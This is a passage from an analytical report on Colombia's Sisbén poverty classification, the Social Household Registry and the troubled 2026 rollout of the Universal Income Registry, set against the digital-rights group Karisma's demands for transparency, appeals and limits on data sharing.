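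The evidence does not show that the Sisbén formula is biased against Venezuelans, Indigenous people or conflict victims. A Venezuelan without papers may never receive a score. Familias en Acción also admitted some families through Indigenous census lists and the register of conflict victims, so gaps in those lists could exclude people whatever their Sisbén score. The DNP could isolate the formula's effect by repeating its simulation from the 2016 reform separately for each group, and it could publish the resulting error rates without revealing the formula's weights.

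## What has the government done since, and were Karisma's demands met?

Since 2020 the government has linked more databases to the classification of poor households. It used them to choose who received a pandemic transfer, turned the result into a permanent registry, and in 2026 began to replace Sisbén with a classification based on income. That change drew more than 112,000 complaints and petitions in a month, and a new government postponed it. Officials have partly met some of Karisma's demands but have not clearly met any of the main ones in full.

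López's 2023 report cites the DNP's answers to information requests, including its 2019 refusal to disclose the formula, but mentions no official reply to *Experimenting with poverty*. It is therefore hard to tell what officials thought of the criticism.

### A transfer that nobody applied for

In 2020, under emergency powers, the government issued Decree 518, which created Ingreso Solidario ("solidarity income"), an unconditional cash transfer for three million recipients. The DNP selected them automatically from a "master database". According to López, the database combined Sisbén III and Sisbén IV records with lists of people already in social programmes. The DNP then linked it to records of health insurance, social security contributions, prisons, the forensic medicine institute, credit bureaus and banks.

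Automatic selection spared people a visit to an office during a pandemic, but it also made selection depend on the databases. The DNP could find the street vendor in Medellín without her doing anything if she had a Sisbén record, but if nobody had ever surveyed her, there was no application form she could use to make herself known.

López accepts that merging these functions made sense in an emergency, but objects to the precedent. The agency that designs the classification also checked the data, chose the recipients and ran the programme, so anyone it wrongly left out had to complain to that same agency.

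### The Social Household Registry

Decree 518 also made the master database the first version of the Social Household Registry (RSH), and Decree 812 of June 2020 set out its basic rules. The DNP runs the registry and may ask public bodies for any information it needs to validate or complete the records. It may also use other databases to update, add to or remove what people said in their Sisbén surveys. The registry includes the benefits each household receives, so officials can see how much help a family gets in total.

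The automatic updates planned for the RSH went further than the 2017 checks, because an outside record would replace a survey answer unless the person disproved it. Information that a bank or phone company had collected for its own purposes could change a household's classification without a new survey. In February 2023 the detailed regulation was still a draft.

The Constitutional Court, which reviews all emergency decrees, examined these two in rulings C-174 and C-382 of 2020 and let both the transfer and the registry stand. In a diagram of the rules, López places the notes "exceptional/transitory", about habeas data, and "purpose limit" near the rulings. Going by these notes, the Court seems to have tolerated a wider use of personal data because it was temporary and had a defined purpose. But López does not set out the Court's reasoning, and it is unclear from the notes alone how tightly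 the rulings bind the DNP now that the emergency is over.

### What Karisma asked for

López says Karisma spent the first year of its work, which led to the 2020 report, trying to understand the modernisation projects and their main problems. Karisma made detailed demands later, partly in response to people who had run into those problems.

In April 2021, days after the government presented Sisbén IV, a group of residents of Soledad, on the Caribbean coast, contacted Karisma. Their classifications had gone up and they did not understand why. Some were waiting for the DNP to verify their information, some could not get health care, and others could not get a survey. López found thousands of similar complaints on the government's social media pages. The government gave a single standard answer, which was that people could dispute the recorded information but not the classification. Complaining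 in person was no easier, because the DNP said it was not responsible for the data and local governments said they were not in charge of the classification.

*Datos y dignidad* (2022) answers this with five requirements, which López drew from Constitutional Court rulings and the recommendations of human rights bodies:

- **Inclusion and accessibility:** people can get a survey or correct their data whenever they need to, free of charge.
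- **Equality and non-discrimination:** the state does not treat applicants as suspects, punish them disproportionately or let companies exploit their data.
- **Transparency and access to information:** definitions and methods are public, and officials can explain a decision to the person it affects.
- **Accountability and public control:** each agency has a clear role, the legislature makes the rules, and people can challenge the results.
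- **Participation and empowerment:** people in poverty have a say in fundamental decisions, including the design of the system.

The 2023 report turned these principles into proposals for regulating Sisbén and the RSH. It proposed that when the DNP finds an inconsistency, it should tell the person which piece of data is in question, which database it came from and how to contest it. The old classification should stand until the state proves the error. López also called for an end to the agreements with the credit bureaus Experian and TransUnion, and for a proportionality test before the DNP links any new database. Under the proposals, the DNP should classify people but have no part in admitting them to programmes or removing them.

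Some of these proposals have drawbacks that López does not consider. Keeping the old classification during a dispute protects a family from a false record, but it also means that a family that no longer qualifies keeps receiving payments, possibly while another waits for a place. Some proposals also depend on others. López wanted neighbourhood councils, community leaders and patients' organisations to help design the algorithm, which they could hardly do while the DNP kept the formula secret.

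In 2024 Karisma and Privacy International sent a submission to Olivier De Schutter, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, ahead of his visit to Colombia. They called Sisbén "exclusionary by design" and asked for a transparent algorithm that outsiders can audit, clear ways to correct data, a right to object to automated decisions, and protection against data sharing without consent. They also supported recommendations from the national ombudsman's office.

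### Did the UN Rapporteur listen?

De Schutter visited Colombia between 26 August and 4 September 2024 and spoke with more than 150 people living in poverty. In *Visit to Colombia*, De Schutter (2025) calls Sisbén's targeting "far from perfect" even in its fourth version. Many of the most vulnerable people live in remote areas and never enter the system, and where armed groups are in control, municipal workers may be unable to register them. The surveys and the information about them are only in Spanish, which shuts out some Indigenous people. He also found that *sisbenizado*, a word for someone registered in Sisbén, had become a term of contempt. He recommended that Colombia consider it a breach of equality to treat people worse in jobs or housing because of their Sisbén group.

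Privacy International lists De Schutter's statement at the end of his visit as an "achieved result" of the submission. The statement highlighted Sisbén's impact on poverty and urged that classification should not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion. The submission came first, which is consistent with that claim, but the matching recommendation in the 2025 report has a different basis. De Schutter asks that informal workers who register a formal job not automatically lose their benefits, because the fear of losing them discourages people from taking formal work. Karisma and Privacy International had instead complained about access to surveys, corrections and remedies.

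De Schutter's closing recommendations do not mention auditing the algorithm, sharing data or objecting to automated decisions. He cites the Constitutional Court and his own earlier work to support his criticism of Sisbén's coverage. The submission may have helped put Sisbén on his agenda, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

De Schutter differed from Karisma on the important question of combining databases. López had warned against joining many of them under the DNP's control, but De Schutter encouraged the government to consolidate its databases in a Universal Income Registry (RUI) and move away from Sisbén, provided that people in poverty took part in the design.

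### How the new income registry works

The legal basis for the RUI is Article 70 of Law 2294 of 2023, the national development plan law. The law puts the DNP in charge of the registry and makes that registry the only instrument for targeting social benefits. A draft decree published by Ámbito Jurídico (2024) traces the RUI to the design of the RSH, when officials concluded that they needed information on high incomes as well as low ones. Decree 875 of July 2024 (Función Pública) lets the DNP use the data behind the RSH and people's own declarations of income. It also ordered a three-phase transition from Sisbén.

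The registry draws on 47 public bodies, against the 13 that López listed for Sisbén IV. They include the tax authority, the civil registry and the education ministry. Tulcan (2026), in *¿Qué información personal medirá el RUI para clasificar a un ciudadano?*, sets out the three kinds of income that the DNP counts:

1. Income from work, such as wages, fees and self-employment, as reported in social security contributions or electronic payrolls.
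2. Other income, such as pensions, interest, severance savings and rents known to the tax authority.
3. An estimated income for people about whom the official records hold no information.

For someone with a payslip, the RUI is a real change from Sisbén IV, because the DNP can use her recorded income instead of predicting it from her schooling and housing materials. But De Schutter reports that 55.9% of workers are informal, and they are the least likely to appear in payroll records. The DNP would still have to estimate the income of the vendor in Medellín. The RUI therefore measures income best for people who are less likely to be poor, and much of the problem with estimates remains for everyone else.

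Payment apps could fill part of the gap. In July 2026, Pulzo's *¿Recibe dinero por Nequi?* reported that the government would consider money people receive through Nequi, a popular app. These receipts are a poor measure of income unless the DNP can tell what they are for. If the vendor's customers send her 900,000 pesos in a month for fruit that cost her 600,000, her income is 300,000 pesos, a third of what her account shows.

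The government had aims beyond keeping records up to date. Natalia Irene Molina, the DNP's director under President Gustavo Petro, argued that the records would strengthen the information families had already given, so that no household in real need would miss the chance of a subsidy. El Cronista also reports an estimate that at least 3.5 million households receive subsidies without being vulnerable. The estimate comes with no explanation of how it was calculated, but if it is right, better income data could free a great deal of money for poor families on waiting lists. The RUI registry would also let the state charge households for water and electricity according to their means, instead of the official "stratum" of their neighbourhood, which now determines what they pay.

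### A start in July, a retreat in September

The RUI began operating on 1 July 2026, and officials expected the transition to take two years. Agencies were not yet supposed to rely on it alone. According to *Presidente Abelardo De la Espriella fortalece y conserva el Sisbén en Colombia* (Narvaez Eraso, 2026), Decree 662 of 26 June required them to move to the RUI from 1 August. For people already identified through Sisbén by the end of July, the transition could last until 31 October. Each agency also had to publish a timetable and explain how it would deal with the public.

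On 1 August the government opened the Ventanilla Social, an online portal for the registry, and many people discovered that their classification had changed. *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén* (Yepes Vidal, 2026) reports that more than 119,000 households were reclassified in the department of Antioquia alone. The DNP received more than 112,000 complaints and petitions about the new categories in August. *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026) reports that the changes threatened to cut off about half the families receiving Renta Ciudadana and the VAT refund for poor households.

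Neither figure is a count of errors, because a person may complain about a correct classification and some of those families may have had incomes that Sisbén missed. But the DNP itself cited the need to correct "distortions" in the classification as a reason for delay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the registry had simply exposed people who did not need help.

The episode also shows the limits of the reassurance Bogotá's planning secretary gave in July, that the RUI did not directly affect eligibility criteria because each agency decides whom to pay. That was true of the criteria, but a family can lose its transfer without any change in them if a programme admits only certain groups and the DNP moves the family out of those groups.

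By then Abelardo De la Espriella had succeeded Petro. According to Erazo Velasquez, the DNP was preparing a decree in early September that would keep Sisbén as the official instrument until 31 July 2027. The RUI would follow in August, and in the meantime officials would adjust its algorithms and the links between databases. The agency that pays the two transfers moved a payment cycle to September while it waited for the decree to be signed.

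The legal timetable is less certain than the headlines suggest. Decree 662 gives the date 31 October 2026, while the 2027 date comes from press reports, and Erazo Velasquez describes a decree that nobody had yet signed. On 6 October, El Espectador was still explaining to households what would happen on 31 October. Sisbén will probably remain in use until the end of July 2027. The new government has postponed the RUI but has not abolished it, and abolishing it would require Congress to change the 2023 law.

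### Karisma's demands and the rules of 2026

Karisma asked for a published formula, but the DNP still keeps the weights of Sisbén IV confidential. The DNP has explained which kinds of income the RUI counts, and a salaried worker could compare that description with her payslips. But a vendor can't learn from it how the DNP estimates her earnings, and that estimate is the part of the new system most like the old formula.

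**Explained classifications.** People can see their information and download a socioeconomic certificate for free through the Ventanilla Social, as Pulzo's *Colombia habilita el Registro Universal de Ingresos* (2026) reported. This is better than having to ask an official, but Karisma wanted people to be told the reason for their result, the database behind each disputed item, and the steps for contesting it.

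**Appeals.** The many complaints in August show that people could reach the DNP, but not that anyone independent reviewed its decisions. Karisma's demand that people keep their old classification until the state settles their dispute came closest to being met. The government is in effect doing this for everyone by keeping Sisbén in force while it deals with the complaints. It acted after mass complaints and a change of president, and no source links the decision to Karisma. The rule for individual disputes under Sisbén has not changed.

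**An end to the credit bureau agreements.** There is no public sign that the DNP has ended its agreements with Experian and TransUnion. The 47 bodies that supply the RUI's data are all public, so the bureaus might have no part in it, but that would not end the agreements. The plan to count Nequi receipts suggests that the use of private financial data will grow.

**Less power for the DNP.** The 2023 law went against this demand by giving the DNP the country's only targeting instrument, with more databases than before. Two features of the arrangement are closer to what López wanted. Congress created the registry by law, although decrees supply most of the detail. The agencies also still decide who receives a benefit, although under Decree 662 the DNP advises them on their criteria for admitting and removing people.

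**Participation.** In December 2024, De Schutter wrote to the government suggesting that people in poverty help test the RUI during its experimental phase, and offered a method. Decree 662 instead requires agencies, until 31 October, to inform beneficiaries about the transition to the finished system. There is no known example of the people the RUI classifies helping to decide how it would measure their income.
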